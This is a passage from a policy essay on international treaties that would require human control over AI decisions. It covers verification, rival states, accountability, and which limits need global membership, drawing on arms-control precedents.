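The two missile treaties each lasted about 30 years, including some of the tensest years of the Cold War, so rivalry doesn't rule out restraint. But the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. Current agreements on human control look much more like that convention than like the missile treaties in their means of checking compliance.

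Agreements can also fail when they leave out a member's main rival. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia never did. In 2025, five members that border Russia decided to leave. Although more than 150 other countries had accepted the ban, these five were in much the same position as a state restraining itself alone, because the ban did not bind Russia.

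States agree most readily to measures that least weaken them relative to their rivals. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A rule that a person must decide doesn't lock in any state's position relative to the others. Bessent similarly said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

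Checking compliance with a treaty requires rivals to reveal information. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after meeting Xi in September, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments still agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. Fujimoto and Benz, who think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, point to the value of such confidence-building measures during the Cold War. These measures don't impose limits, but a government that has received honest answers about a few accidents may be more willing to believe later answers.

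So the fifth premise is partly right. A treaty can get states to accept limits that none would risk adopting alone, because it removes their fear of falling behind. But states will still be tempted to cheat unless somebody can detect it, and nobody can yet do that for most kinds of delegation to AI.

### Whose control a treaty protects

Even a treaty that every government kept might do little for ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if the state is used to protect people from an automated economy, those people will depend on an institution that may also stop needing them. A treaty would give that state inspectors, logs of decisions and control over who may buy chips.

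Requiring "human control" does little to stop one person from controlling an army, since control by a dictator is still human control. An army in which one general approves all actions and machines carry them out could satisfy every agreement discussed so far, even though it would no longer have the thousands of soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd.

Naming a responsible person also protects civilians less if nobody can put that person on trial. The UN experts' December draft required states to hold individuals accountable for how they use autonomous weapons. But the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers pledged in the Shenzhen declaration to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts.

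Treaties can give a role to people outside government. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, individuals can take their own government to an international court. In the International Labour Organization, unions and employers vote on conventions alongside governments. If a treaty on human control worked like this, someone who lost a disability benefit could demand to know who made the decision and question that official before an outside judge. Thousands of such complaints would also provide more evidence of staged approval than an annual inspection could. But a government can ignore the court or leave the treaty. Russia, for example, was expelled from the Council of Europe in 2022 and then ceased to be a party to the convention. A government has less to fear from ignoring the court or leaving once it doesn't need its citizens.

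### Which limits need the whole world

A treaty limit has to bind only the rivals that could gain enough from other parties' restraint to make those parties abandon it. For many decisions, few or no rivals could gain that much.

| What stays with people | Who has to accept the limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on benefits, court cases and police work | One state | Foreign rivals gain almost nothing |
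| Freight prices, drivers' hours and work at ports | Countries that share a market or transport routes | Distant firms can't easily do the work |
| Consulting, design and other remote services | Most large economies | Suppliers can work from almost anywhere |
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | The nine nuclear-armed states | Nobody else has them |
| Attacks on people by autonomous weapons | Nearly every state, including exporters | Cheap weapons spread, also to armed groups |
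| Key decisions in AI research | States with leading developers, mainly the United States and China | A fast enough lead could leave others far behind |

About 50 countries, from Portugal to Kazakhstan, already belong to AETR, a regional treaty that sets limits on driving time like the EU's for lorries on international journeys. Those countries could add a rule that a person must set drivers' hours and answer their complaints. Larkfield would then face the same rule as nearly every haulier that could take its loads to Europe. The rule wouldn't need to cover hauliers in Brazil, because they don't compete for those loads.

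Of the treaties on human control, one on autonomous weapons needs the widest membership, but states could agree on separate rules for different weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would weaken an army less than a rule requiring human approval before it shoots down a missile, and the Red Cross already wants states to ban weapons that target people and only restrict others. If the major powers refuse both the ban and the restrictions, a smaller group could still agree not to export autonomous weapons, which would slow their spread to militias without weakening members' own defenses.

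Remote services are the hardest case for a treaty, because it would need many members and the services leave almost no evidence of who made a decision. A treaty on AI research would need far fewer signatories, perhaps only two at first, and inspectors could visit the handful of companies that do the research. But the potential military and economic value of AI research gives both governments a strong reason to refuse. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
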